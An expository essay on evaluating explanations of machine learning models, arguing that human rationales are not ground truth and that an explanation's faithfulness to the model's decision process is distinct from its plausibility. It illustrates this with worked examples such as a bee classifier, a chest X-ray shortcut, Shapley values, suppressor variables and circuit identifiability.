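# Ground truth for explanations of machine learning models, and why human explanations do not supply it

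## What it means to check an explanation of a prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a trained model gave a particular answer. It is needed mostly because of neural networks, which turn an input into an output using millions of numbers that no programmer set by hand. An engineer can print out all of those numbers and still not be able to tell a doctor why a scan came back as "tumour". Since about 2014, researchers have proposed hundreds of procedures for explaining such answers. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that these procedures often disagree about the same model. Choosing between them requires something to check their explanations against.

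### A photograph, a prediction and a heatmap

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) uses the example of a classifier that sorts photographs of insects into bees and flies. To build such a classifier, its makers collect photographs, label each one correctly, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels. The trained model can be treated here as a fixed function f. Given a new photograph x, it returns a prediction f(x), such as "bee" with a score of 0.9 out of 1.

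An explanation method is a separate procedure that takes the trained model and a prediction and returns a statement of what produced the prediction. That statement can be a sentence, a list of rules or a similar example. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) report in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that the most common form is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a measurement) an importance score for its contribution to the prediction. The scores make a heatmap when they are laid over a photograph as colours.

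One simple way to produce a heatmap is to cover each small patch of the photograph in turn with a grey square, run the model again and record how far the score for "bee" falls. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.3, that patch gets a strong colour. If it stays at 0.9, the patch stays blank. Covering a patch is an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to an input or to a model's internal state, made to see whether the output changes. Ordinary training photographs don't contain these grey squares, so part of the drop in score may be a reaction to the square itself. Other methods leave the photograph unchanged and calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel, and they may well colour the same photograph differently.

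Suppose the heatmap for this photograph highlights the flower the insect is sitting on, but almost none of the insect. Is the heatmap wrong?

### Three candidates for the ground truth

Ground truth is the reference used to judge whether an answer is correct. An entomologist can identify the insect, so there is little dispute about whether the prediction "bee" is correct. The heatmap could be checked against at least three different references, which may give different results.

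One can check an explanation against the facts that make the label true. Bees have two pairs of wings and flies have one, so a heatmap that highlighted the wings would mark a real difference between them.

Many people asked to justify the label "bee" would point to the yellow and black stripes. Researchers call this a human rationale, meaning the words, image regions or reasons that a person marks or writes down as the grounds for a label. A rationale can differ from the biology, because many hoverflies, which are flies, have the same stripes. A person can therefore label a bee correctly and honestly cite its stripes, even though the stripes don't prove that it is a bee.

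An explanation can also be checked against the model's decision process. A decision process is the causal chain of steps by which a model or a person gets from an input to an answer. If most of the bees in the training photographs sat on flowers and most of the flies sat on window panes, petals predict the label in that collection, and training may have produced a model that responds to petals. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but that people regard as irrelevant to the task is called a shortcut. The heatmap on the flower correctly describes the decision process of a model that uses this shortcut, while a heatmap on the stripes would be false.

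"Why is this a bee?", "why would a person say so?" and "why did the model output 'bee'?" are separate questions, and an explanation method is supposed to answer the third. One reason people confuse them is that, with a good model and an easy photograph, the wings, the stripes and the parts of the image the model used may all fall in roughly the same patch of pixels. Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue from this distinction that only the model's decision process can be the reference. That process is also harder to obtain than the answers to the other two questions. A person can give a rationale in a few minutes, but a full account of what a large network computed is usually what the explanation method was meant to supply.

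### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Other papers call faithfulness "correctness", "fidelity" or "truthfulness", and call plausibility "coherence" or "persuasiveness".

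An explanation can be plausible to people, or faithful to how the system reached its decision, without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that learned from human-written sentences to write a justification for each decision. Its justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing in the set-up makes them reflect the steps that led to the decision.

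The heatmap on the flower shows why faithfulness is hard to judge by eye. The model and the explanation method can each go wrong, and the viewer sees only the resulting heatmap.

| | The method is faithful | The method is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the insect | The heatmap marks the insect | The heatmap may mark the flower |
| The model used the flower | The heatmap marks the flower | The heatmap may mark the insect |

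A heatmap that highlights the flower could mean that the model is bad and the explanation method is good, or the reverse. A heatmap that highlights the insect is also ambiguous, because the model and the method could both be good or both be bad. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of metrics for explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe the same four combinations and find that a viewer who relies on visual plausibility reaches a correct conclusion in only one. The worst outcome is probably the bottom right cell, where a heatmap on the insect reassures the viewer although the model has learned to recognise flowers.

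### How a human rationale becomes a yardstick

Looking at a few heatmaps is a weak test, so researchers want a numerical score. To get one from human rationales, they need a set of annotated inputs. Sometimes they ask people to mark what they consider relevant. Often, though, they reuse annotations made for another purpose, such as the outlines of objects in a photograph collection, as DFKI, the German research centre behind *Unifying VXAI*, notes on the review's website. An annotator who outlined a bee in one of those photographs wasn't giving a reason for anything, but the evaluators use the outline as a stand-in for a reason.

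Next comes an overlap score, a number for the similarity between the model's explanation and the human rationale. The usual choice for images is intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. Suppose that the heatmap highlights 100 pixels, that the human mask covers 120, and that 60 pixels lie in both. The combined area is 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels, because the shared pixels must count only once. So:

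overlap score = 60 / 160 = 0.375

A perfect match would score 1, and two regions that nowhere touch would score 0.

The figure of 100 pixels depends on where the evaluator sets the cut-off, because a heatmap has graded colours and someone must decide which pixels count as highlighted. If a lower cut-off expands the highlighted region to 200 pixels, including the whole mask, the score becomes 120 / 200 = 0.6, even though the model, photograph and explanation method are the same. Some other scores need no cut-off. The "pointing game" checks only whether the highest-scoring point falls inside the human region, and a rank correlation compares the order of importance in the heatmap and the human annotation.

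Evaluators apply the same procedure to text, with words in place of pixels. An annotator reads a film review, labels it "positive" and marks "superb acting". The explanation method scores every word, and the evaluator compares the scores with the marked words. ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2019, is an early text benchmark built on such human rationales. When explanations are themselves sentences, evaluators commonly use scores from machine translation and summarisation, which count the words and phrases an explanation shares with a reference sentence.

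The figure of 0.375 compares two regions of a photograph, one from an explanation method and one from a person. The model affects the number only through the heatmap, and the formula does not measure whether the heatmap represents the model correctly. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about metrics that measure agreement with prior knowledge, noting that this knowledge is independent of the model and may not match its true mechanism.

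Scoring explanations against human masks can rank explanation methods in the wrong order. A method that ignored the model and outlined the most prominent object in any photograph would do well on the classifier that relies on flowers. It would outline the bee and score well against the human mask, while a faithful method would mark the flower and score close to zero. This method is hypothetical, but Nauta and colleagues recount a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that real heatmaps can closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture and needs no trained model.

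To treat the overlap score as evidence of faithfulness, an evaluator must also assume, as DFKI states explicitly, that if the model's predictions are accurate, the model must have reached them on the intended grounds. Some evaluators therefore restrict the comparison to inputs that the model labels correctly and with confidence. This filters out errors and uncertain predictions but not shortcuts, because a model that responds to petals will be both correct and confident about every bee on a flower.

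### How common the practice is

The fullest count of how explanation methods are evaluated, now dated, comes from Nauta and colleagues, who searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and found 312 papers that introduced such a method. A third of those papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked sensible, while 181 (58 per cent) included a quantitative evaluation. Jin, Li and Hamarneh, working from that review, report that 68 of the 181 (37.6 per cent) used plausibility as a criterion, more than used any of the other eleven properties in the scheme. The category is a little wider than agreement with human rationales, because it also includes comparing one explanation method with another. Nauta and colleagues also report that 73 papers measured exactly one property, often plausibility. They say plausibility should not stand in for faithfulness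 and recommend that researchers test the two independently.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh also cite a study of 25 machine learning practitioners, eight of whom (32 per cent) chose an explanation method by its plausibility. The study shows that the habit exists outside academic papers, but it is too small to show much about how common the habit is.

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed newer metrics, gathering 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one and sorting them into 41 groups. Eighteen groups aim directly at faithfulness and twelve at plausibility, but the group with the most publications, 119, compares explanations with a dataset that supplies a ground truth. On its page for that group, DFKI lists 69 works that used human annotations and 50 that used synthetic data, which experimenters construct so that the correct explanation is known beforehand. DFKI treats comparison with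 human annotations as a test of plausibility and comparison with synthetic data as a test of faithfulness, and describes the use of human annotations as "more common in practice but inherently less reliable".

These figures do not show whether the practice has grown or shrunk since 2020, because Nauta and colleagues counted how papers tested their new methods, while Dembinsky and colleagues counted proposals for metrics and excluded reuse. A metric proposed in one paper and adopted in many others would therefore appear only once in the second count.

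Researchers still compare models' explanations with human ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, describes a hate-speech benchmark whose annotators highlighted the text that justified their decisions, and says that these highlights could serve as ground-truth explanations for overlap scores. The survey rightly treats this as a test of plausibility, but "ground truth" is a strong term for a highlighted phrase. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper about language models' explanations of their own answers, observes that researchers still generally measure plausibility by closeness to a human explanation. It objects that a single reference explanation ignores legitimate variation. Several explanations may be valid on ambiguous or subjective tasks, and what counts as plausible depends on the judge's expertise and background.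 For example, an entomologist who marked an insect's wings and a passer-by who marked its stripes would give the same heatmap different scores.

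## The argument that the model's decision process is the reference

An overlap score measures an explanation's correctness only if a human rationale is the right reference. Jin, Li and Hamarneh say it is not. In the abstract of the 2025 revision of *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* they write that "human explanations are not the ground truth for XAI". Their central argument is about sources of knowledge.

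### The premises

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A prediction is a statement about the world, or about the label that people would give. "This X-ray shows pneumonia" is correct if the patient has pneumonia.
2. An explanation of a prediction is a statement about the model. "The model output 'pneumonia' because of this region" is correct if that region did produce the output.
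3. What a model learned can differ from what its makers meant it to learn.
4. A person's reasons for a label come from that person's own decision process, which runs independently of the model's.
5. A human explanation of the label is therefore not the reference for an explanation of the model's output, even where the two have the same content.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is close to a definition. Jin, Li and Hamarneh define explainable AI as the attempt to give reasons for a model's prediction process, and conclude that the ground truth must lie in that process. Anyone who wants to keep human rationales as the ground truth has to dispute this premise.

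Premise 3 describes an epistemic gap, a difference between what people know about a task and what a model trained on it has picked up. The conclusion doesn't strictly need this gap. If a model had learned exactly the method a radiologist uses, her rationale would still be a statement about her that happened to be true of the model too. But without the gap, a human rationale could safely stand in for the model's decision process, and the dispute would have little practical interest.

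Testing an explanation method is like testing a microscope, with the model as the specimen. A technician tests a microscope by inserting a slide with lines ruled at a known spacing and checking for the same spacing in the image. A textbook drawing of a healthy cell would be the wrong reference, because a good microscope pointed at a diseased cell will produce an image unlike the drawing. The analogy is imperfect because the technician knows the spacing of the lines beforehand, while an engineer usually doesn't know the decision process of a trained network. The decision process is still the right reference, even though this makes it hard to use.

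Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue in an appendix that an explanation of a model's decision process does not rest on human knowledge just because people supplied the training data and labels. The objection they address is that the decision process rests on human knowledge through the data and labels, so an explanation that rests on the decision process must indirectly rest on human knowledge too. They answer that a model is a useful simplification of its training data and of what people know, but it never represents them fully, so nobody can substitute one for the other.

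This point comes from complexity science, though a simpler version seems to be enough. Labels convey a person's verdict without the reasons for it. A file that pairs each X-ray with "pneumonia" or "healthy" does not record where the radiologist looked, and many different rules may fit the same labels.

### An X-ray with a hospital's marker

A constructed case shows how far apart the two explanations can be. Suppose that developers train a model on 2,000 chest X-rays, half from hospital A, which treats seriously ill patients, and half from hospital B, which mostly does routine check-ups. At A, 900 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia. At B, 100 of the 1,000 do. Technicians at A also place a small metal letter at the edge of the plate, which leaves a white mark in the corner of every image. A model could learn to output "pneumonia" whenever the letter is present and "healthy" whenever it is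 absent. It would be right about 900 patients at each hospital:

accuracy = (900 + 900) / 2,000 = 90 per cent

It would reach that figure without using the lungs at all.

One patient at A has pneumonia, and the model outputs "pneumonia" with a score of 0.95. A radiologist looking at the same image agrees and points to a white patch in the lower right lung. An engineer then edits the image to find out what the model used. Erasing the letter lowers the score to 0.05, while blurring the patch leaves it at 0.95. Pasting the letter onto the X-ray of a healthy patient from B raises that image's score from 0.05 to 0.95.

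| Explanation | As an account of the disease | As an account of the radiologist's decision | As an account of the model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Because of the white patch in the lung" | Correct | Correct | False |
| "Because of the letter in the corner" | False | False | Correct |

The radiologist gave good evidence that the patient has pneumonia, which is what she knows about. But an evaluator who used her outline of the patch as ground truth would reject the only correct explanation of the model, as with the bee on the flower. This error would matter once the developers sold the model to a hospital that uses no letters, where it would output "healthy" for every patient, even those with pneumonia. A buyer could have predicted this failure from the explanation in the lower row.

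The model's errors show the problem with the human reference even more clearly. At A, 100 patients don't have pneumonia, but the model labels them all "pneumonia" because of the letter. The radiologist can't give grounds for that label because she would never have chosen it. The same is true of the 100 patients with pneumonia at B whom the model calls healthy. She therefore has no rationale for 200 of the model's 2,000 predictions, although each has a cause. These are probably the predictions a doctor would most want explained.

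Jin, Li and Hamarneh also argue from the purpose of explanations. Models make errors, learn shortcuts and sometimes pick up real patterns that nobody knew about, and one main use of an explanation is to reveal such unexpected behavior. The researchers compare an explanation method to a red team, a group that attacks its own side's software to find weaknesses, and to a reviewer of scientific papers. A journal that rewarded reviewers for agreeable reports would soon receive agreeable reports, and the researchers expect a similar result when developers select explanation methods for agreement with people. This argument is separate from the one about sources of knowledge, and its strength depends on what the explanation is for, so it is stronger for someone auditing a model than for someone who wants a picture for a lecture.

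### What people can judge

The argument still allows comparing a model's predictions with human answers. Radiologists can check a diagnosis without the model by examining the patient, ordering a laboratory test or asking a colleague. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, human judgement may be the only standard of correctness. But a radiologist can't tell from her expertise in X-rays how the network computed its score from the image.

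People can also judge whether a model relies on good reasons. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks (networks that process items and the links between them), uses human rationales as the ground truth for whether a trained model is "right for the right reasons". The paper nevertheless objects to calling an explanation "accurate" just because it resembles a human rationale.

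That use of rationales is legitimate, but it depends on a faithful explanation. In the X-ray case, the engineer has to show that the model used the metal letter before the radiologist can object that the letter is not a valid basis for a diagnosis.

Once developers know about the fault, they can train the model to use the lung. Jin, Li and Hamarneh accept human knowledge as a guide for this training, provided that it changes what the model learns. Removing the letters from the training images and retraining from scratch could produce a better model. Switching to an explanation method that tends to highlight the lungs would leave the model unchanged and hide the fault.

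Jin, Li and Hamarneh argue that comparison with a human explanation seems natural because of two assumptions people make about one another. People assume that a person's explanation has some connection with the grounds for their decision, and that good explanations go with good decisions. If a colleague defends a diagnosis with silly reasons, it makes sense to doubt the diagnosis. An explanation method can produce output in the form of an explanation without satisfying either assumption, so someone has to test it.

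### Rules for testing faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg had already used much the same view to advise evaluators against asking people to judge the quality of an explanation in a test of faithfulness. They reason that anyone who could tell whether the explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need an explanation. For similar reasons, nobody can supply correct explanations to train a method on.

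They also rule out gold labels, the correct answers that human annotators provide. An explanation method should work on wrong predictions, such as the 200 errors in the X-ray case, as well as right ones. Gold labels also bring in people's views about what the model ought to do.

The reason given for excluding human judgement is a little too quick. The engineer who erased the letter is human, and she learned something about which explanation was faithful from the change in the score, not from how sensible the explanation looked. The rule is sound if it excludes judgement by appearance, but it can't sensibly exclude people from designing and reading the tests.

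Another rule in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* is that an explanation should not be judged true to the model because it helps people make better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, since highlighted commas look suspicious and lead them to reject the answer, but every highlight would be false as an account of what the model used.

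How much it matters that an explanation matches the model's decision process depends on how the explanation is used. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a judge who uses a model to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the judge wrongly believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning, the defendant may have to respond to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

### Faithful to the model or to the patient

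Premise 2 assumes that a person who asks for an explanation wants to know about the model. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, shows that this is often unclear. In his example, a highly accurate model diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and both he and his doctor want to know why the model made this diagnosis. They might want to know what in the model led to the output, or what in Jack's body accounts for the disease, assuming he has it. Watson observes that researchers agree explanations should be faithful but often fail to specify what they should be faithful to.

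Explaining the model's diagnosis takes different work from explaining the disease. If the model is fixed, always gives the same output for the same input, and can be queried without limit, an engineer can change one of Jack's measurements at a time and see whether the diagnosis changes. If lowering the recorded heart rate alone removes the diagnosis, then heart rate was a cause of the model's output. That doesn't show that heart rate helps cause the disease. It may only be a proxy for an unmeasured mechanism, and a patient exactly like Jack except for a slower heart may be biologically impossible. Watson notes that the factors that determine the model's output can differ from those that cause the disease, even when every prediction is correct.

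Watson finds the same ambiguity behind a long dispute over how to measure a feature's importance. One common procedure shuffles a feature's values among the cases and records how much worse the model performs. If the feature is pregnancy and the data also include sex, shuffling creates records of pregnant men. The model may do badly on these impossible cases, and pregnancy may get a high score even if it has no bearing on the outcome. Critics therefore prefer conditional measures, which estimate what a feature adds once the other features are known. Defenders of simpler, marginal measures such as shuffling reply that the model contains no rule against pregnant men, and that they want to describe the model. Watson thinks both sides are right, but about different targets. He recommends marginal measures for someone who suspects that the model misdiagnosed Jack because of his race. Conditional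 measures suit a doctor who trusts the model and hopes to learn about the disease from it.

This limits premise 2 to questions about the model, rather than every question people ask when using one. It gives little support for using human rationales as the reference, though. If Jack is asking about his body, the facts about his body determine whether an answer is true. His doctor's opinion is evidence about those facts, perhaps the best he can get, but she can be wrong. Her rationale would be the reference only if Jack wanted to know how doctors arrive at such a diagnosis.

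### Whether explanations give a model's reasons

Some philosophers reject the view of a model as a specimen. Zerilli and, separately, Baum and colleagues argue that explainable AI reveals a model's reasons for its classifications. This suggests an objection to Jin, Li and Hamarneh. People judge whether reasons are good and relevant by human norms, so if an explanation gives reasons, human norms would seem to help determine whether it is correct.

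Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies that the idea fails on either of the main views of what a reason explanation is. On one family of views, a reason is a state that causes or disposes someone to act, together with an attitude that something counts in favour of the action. Smoke makes a smoke alarm ring, but the alarm doesn't regard smoke as counting in favour of ringing, so on these views it doesn't ring for a reason. Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's internal states could supply such an attitude.

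The other family treats a reason explanation as an interpretation that shows a decision in a favourable light from the decision-maker's perspective. Anyone who offers one must be able to say accurately why the decision seemed good to the decision-maker, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. According to Graff, neither opaque models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. He recommends treating the output as a causal explanation and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much and rely on the model too heavily.

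This reply depends on contested theories of what reasons are. It also concerns classifiers, and a language model that writes about its own aims may be a harder case, at least on the interpretative view. But the objection fails even if models do have reasons. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her accent, then says he did so because she arrived late. Lateness might justify the rejection by ordinary norms, but it is not why he rejected her. Norms can settle whether a reason is a good one, but finding out whether it was his reason requires looking at how he decided, and the same would be true of a model.

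### What the audience decides

Another objection is that perhaps the audience should set the standard. People explain things to one another, and an explanation that nobody understands has failed, however accurate it is. The best evidence for this comes from Jacovi and Goldberg themselves. Their 2020 paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examines text classifiers made of two parts. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers generally accept the selected words as a faithful explanation, because the predictor provably received nothing else.

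However, the selector can make the decision itself and pass it to the predictor in code. It might select words near the beginning of a text for one label and near the end for another, and the predictor could then ignore what the words mean. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether the label could be predicted from the selection pattern by training a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words. On a set of news articles, where guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy, the classifier reached between 35 and 42 per cent using the patterns from three published systems. They point out that nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using the pattern, though the result doesn't prove that they did. Readers will assume that the meaning of the highlighted words mattered, which could be false even when the highlight meets the usual definition of faithfulness.

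Jacovi and Goldberg agree that faithfulness is not enough. They draw on an observation from social science that people who hear an explanation attribute intentions as well as causes, for instance that the system summarised the text before deciding. An explanation should therefore be both faithful and "aligned", meaning that the model behaves in the way the audience will take the explanation to imply. In their design, the predictor decides from the full text, the selector then picks words as evidence, and a final check confirms that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. The highlighted words are not meant to include everything that mattered, but they support the decision in the sense that a reader would expect.

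Jacovi and Goldberg don't conclude that explanations of models should resemble human ones. People explain things for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, and Jacovi and Goldberg think plausibility serves persuasion. Someone who uses a model wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded to accept it.

Suppose a model wrongly labels this invented film review negative because of the word "Iran": "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the label. But the selector highlights "disappointed", because developers have trained it to imitate human rationales, and people avoid citing a country as grounds for disliking a film. The attempt to please the audience has made the explanation less true, since it presents the error as an innocent mistake about "disappointed" and hides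 the model's prejudice against "Iran".

The audience decides which question the explanation has to answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use the sentence "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good answer if the alternative was to drink nothing but a poor one if the alternative was tea. Similarly, a doctor may ask why a model output "pneumonia" rather than "healthy", or rather than "heart failure", and the correct answers may differ. She can also ask for words instead of a heatmap, or for less detail. Once she has settled these things, the model's behaviour determines whether the answer is true.

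### Ground truths as human constructions

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) raise a more general doubt in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that every ground truth is a human construction. People decide what to observe, which instruments to use, what the possible labels are and who assigns them, and different decisions produce different ground truths for the same task. In one of their examples, a model trained to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain was 74 per cent accurate. When researchers relabelled the same pixels with 5 broader types, a new model reached 92 per cent. Högberg and colleagues hold that nobody can say which set of labels is right without knowing what the labels are for. A team choosing a landing site for a rover might need all 14 types or only 5.

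If so, one might object that the model's decision process is only one constructed reference among others, and that an evaluator could just as well choose the human rationale.

Högberg and colleagues write about datasets of labels, but their point partly applies to explanations. When the engineer erased the letter from the X-ray, she had to decide what to put in its place and how large a fall in the score to count as important. She could have described the result in terms of pixels, named objects or units inside the network. Another engineer might have made different choices and reported a somewhat different explanation, so anyone who uses such a reference should state how they made it.

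However, these are choices about how to describe the model. The maps with 14 and 5 types of terrain are both maps of Mars, but a map of a desert on Earth would not be, whatever categories it used. Scientists sometimes collect data at similar sites on Earth when they have too little from a distant planet, and Högberg and colleagues remark that this raises further questions about how reliable such sites are. A radiologist's outline is a similar substitute when an evaluator uses it in place of a model's decision process. It may be reasonable for some models, but the evaluator needs evidence that the outline and the decision process are alike, and part of that evidence has to come from the model.

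## Whether a model's computation fixes one correct explanation

An explanation would be easiest to check against a model's decision process if that process had exactly one correct description. In one sense it does, because anyone with a network's file can print out every operation, but the full printout would be unreadable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network only to tell handwritten zeros from handwritten ones, and even that network has about 117,000 connection weights. An explanation therefore has to omit most of the printout, and there is more than one way to do that.

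### Complete but unreadable

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez bases a dilemma on this difficulty, in reply to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who claim that no phenomenon is too complex to explain. On their view, an explanation of why a network put an image in a certain class can list every weight, connection and input value, because the output can be deduced from them, even if the number of premises makes the deduction harder to read.

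Páez argues that the claim "opaque models are explainable" is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is the set of causes of a prediction, known or unknown, because every prediction has causes. He thinks it is false for deep networks if an explanation must be a true text that people can produce and understand.

He gives two arguments for calling it false. The first is that a network transforms its inputs many times in non-linear ways, so the effect of changing one input depends on all the others, and nobody can translate the weights back into statements about the original features. The second is that many different sets of weights predict equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced an output. The second argument seems weak. The training data may not determine the weights, but training produces one particular set, and anyone who has the file containing it can read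 it.

The argument from non-linearity is better, but it applies only to a translation of the whole network. Without interpreting any weights, the engineer in the X-ray case produced the short, true statement that erasing the letter lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.05. Páez also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that explanations "must be wrong", since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model. Her point is fair when the explanation is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the original and gives different outputs for some inputs, but the engineer's statement is incomplete without being wrong.

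People can make true statements about a network that are short enough to read, but those statements will be partial. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes this tension as a trade-off between completeness and understandability, and adds that explanations are "almost never unique". A reader can see the whole computation of a very small function and still find several explanations of it.

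### Two features that are each enough

Suppose a bank's model flags a payment if it goes abroad (x1 = 1) or exceeds £5,000 (x2 = 1):

f(x1, x2) = x1 OR x2

A customer sends £8,000 abroad, so the input is (1, 1) and the model outputs 1, meaning "flag". The baseline is a small domestic payment, (0, 0), for which the model outputs 0. What made the model flag the customer's payment?

One way to find out is to remove each feature in turn by setting it to its baseline value. Since f(0, 1) = 1 and f(1, 0) = 1, removing either feature alone doesn't change the output. This method, like the grey square on the photograph, would therefore score both features zero, even though removing both would cancel the flag.

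Another common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and were meant for dividing a payout fairly among players. The method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, records how much each addition changes the output, and averages over all possible orders. Here there are two orders:

x1 first: x1 adds f(1, 0) − f(0, 0) = 1, then x2 adds f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 0

x2 first: x2 adds f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, then x1 adds f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 0

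Each feature adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

An explanation can also give a sufficient reason, meaning one that is enough on its own to produce the flag. "Because the payment went abroad" is a sufficient reason, since f(1, 0) = 1, and so is "because it was over £5,000", since f(0, 1) = 1.

The scores 0 and 1/2 for the same payment are both correct because they answer different questions. The 0 means that changing only the destination would not have cancelled the flag. The 1/2 is each feature's share of the total change in output. If the bank had used x1 AND x2 instead, each feature would again get 1/2, although removing either one would now cancel the flag. Someone who sees only the two Shapley values therefore can't tell which rule the bank uses. When an explanation method gives a number without stating the question it answers, readers can easily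 misinterpret it, even if the number is calculated correctly.

### A feature that says nothing about the label

A baker wants a model that predicts how much flour is in a bowl. The model receives the reading on the scale, x1, which is the flour plus the bowl, and the weight of the empty bowl, x2. The flour is the signal and the bowl is the noise:

x1 = signal + noise

x2 = noise

The best possible model is x1 − x2. With 500 g of flour in a 200 g bowl, it computes 700 − 200 = 500. But if the baker picks bowls at random, the bowl's weight alone gives no information about the amount of flour. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by removing unwanted variation from another feature.

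Suppressors also occur in medicine. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Should an explanation mark age as important?

Haufe and colleagues think that it usually should not. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that any feature a method marks as significantly important be statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model tries to predict. Many popular methods fail this condition, including plain gradients, counterfactual explanations, and LIME and SHAP, which both score features by varying the input. The conditional measures that Watson recommends for learning about a disease do not reliably avoid the problem, because once the scale reading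 is known, the bowl's weight supplies exactly the information that was missing. Faithfulness tests that remove a feature and check whether predictions get worse have the same problem. Predictions do get worse without x2, so a method that highlights x2 passes.

Their case rests on what people do with explanations. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that older patients are more likely to have the disease. A scientist may start looking for a biological link that doesn't exist. An auditor may find that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex and call the model discriminatory, when it was using that information to remove the influence of sex from some other measurement.

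Haufe and colleagues question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all. In their example, x1 is the label minus x2, so the best model adds the two instead of subtracting, but the same argument applies to the bowl. If the baker switches to a bowl that is 100 g heavier, both x1 and x2 rise by 100 g and the output stays at 500. If the baker keeps the bowl but types in 300 g by mistake, the output falls to 400. We therefore have to specify which change we mean before we can say whether the output depends on x2.

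The rival view is right about how people misread heatmaps, but it is less convincing as a general definition of a correct explanation. The model does subtract x2, even though x2 is not associated with the amount of flour. A highlight on x2 is therefore correct as a statement about the computation, and it misleads readers when they take it for a statement about the data. Haufe and colleagues accept that correctness depends on what someone needs to know, and they mention a developer who wants to find every feature the model uses in order to delete the rest. That developer needs to know about x2, because deleting it would ruin the model.

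Defining correctness by association makes it depend on the data as well as the model, but still not on an expert's opinion. Haufe and colleagues regard human judgement as important but insufficient, since experts can accept incorrect explanations and reject correct ones. If a model relies on a real statistical pattern that nobody has noticed, an expert would reject an explanation that shows it. And if a method highlights a suppressor every time, experts may come to believe wrongly that the feature carries information about the target, and then approve later explanations because they highlight it.

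### Several algorithms for one network

In the payment and flour examples, different questions had different answers. A single question is more troubling if it has many answers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, narrow it down to one value. Two numbers that add up to 10 are not identifiable from their sum, however precisely it is measured, but learning their difference as well would identify them.

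Méloux and colleagues examined identifiability in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into an algorithm that people can read. They trained very small networks on tasks such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A programmer could write XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both versions give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which steps a given network performs.

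One of these networks had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a computer to check every possibility. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in it, meaning parts of the network that still give every correct answer when the rest is removed. They then searched for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the units' actual values. They found an average of 535.8 such interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

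The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the researchers found no further significant change beyond four gates. In the network for handwritten digits, they could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

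These are toy networks, and nobody can run such a count on a large language model. Also, 85 circuits can each be enough to produce XOR, just as going abroad and exceeding £5,000 were each enough for the flag. The circuits conflict only if each is claimed to be the one the network relies on. Researchers often write as if they had found *the* circuit, but testing only whether a circuit reproduces the outputs doesn't support that claim.

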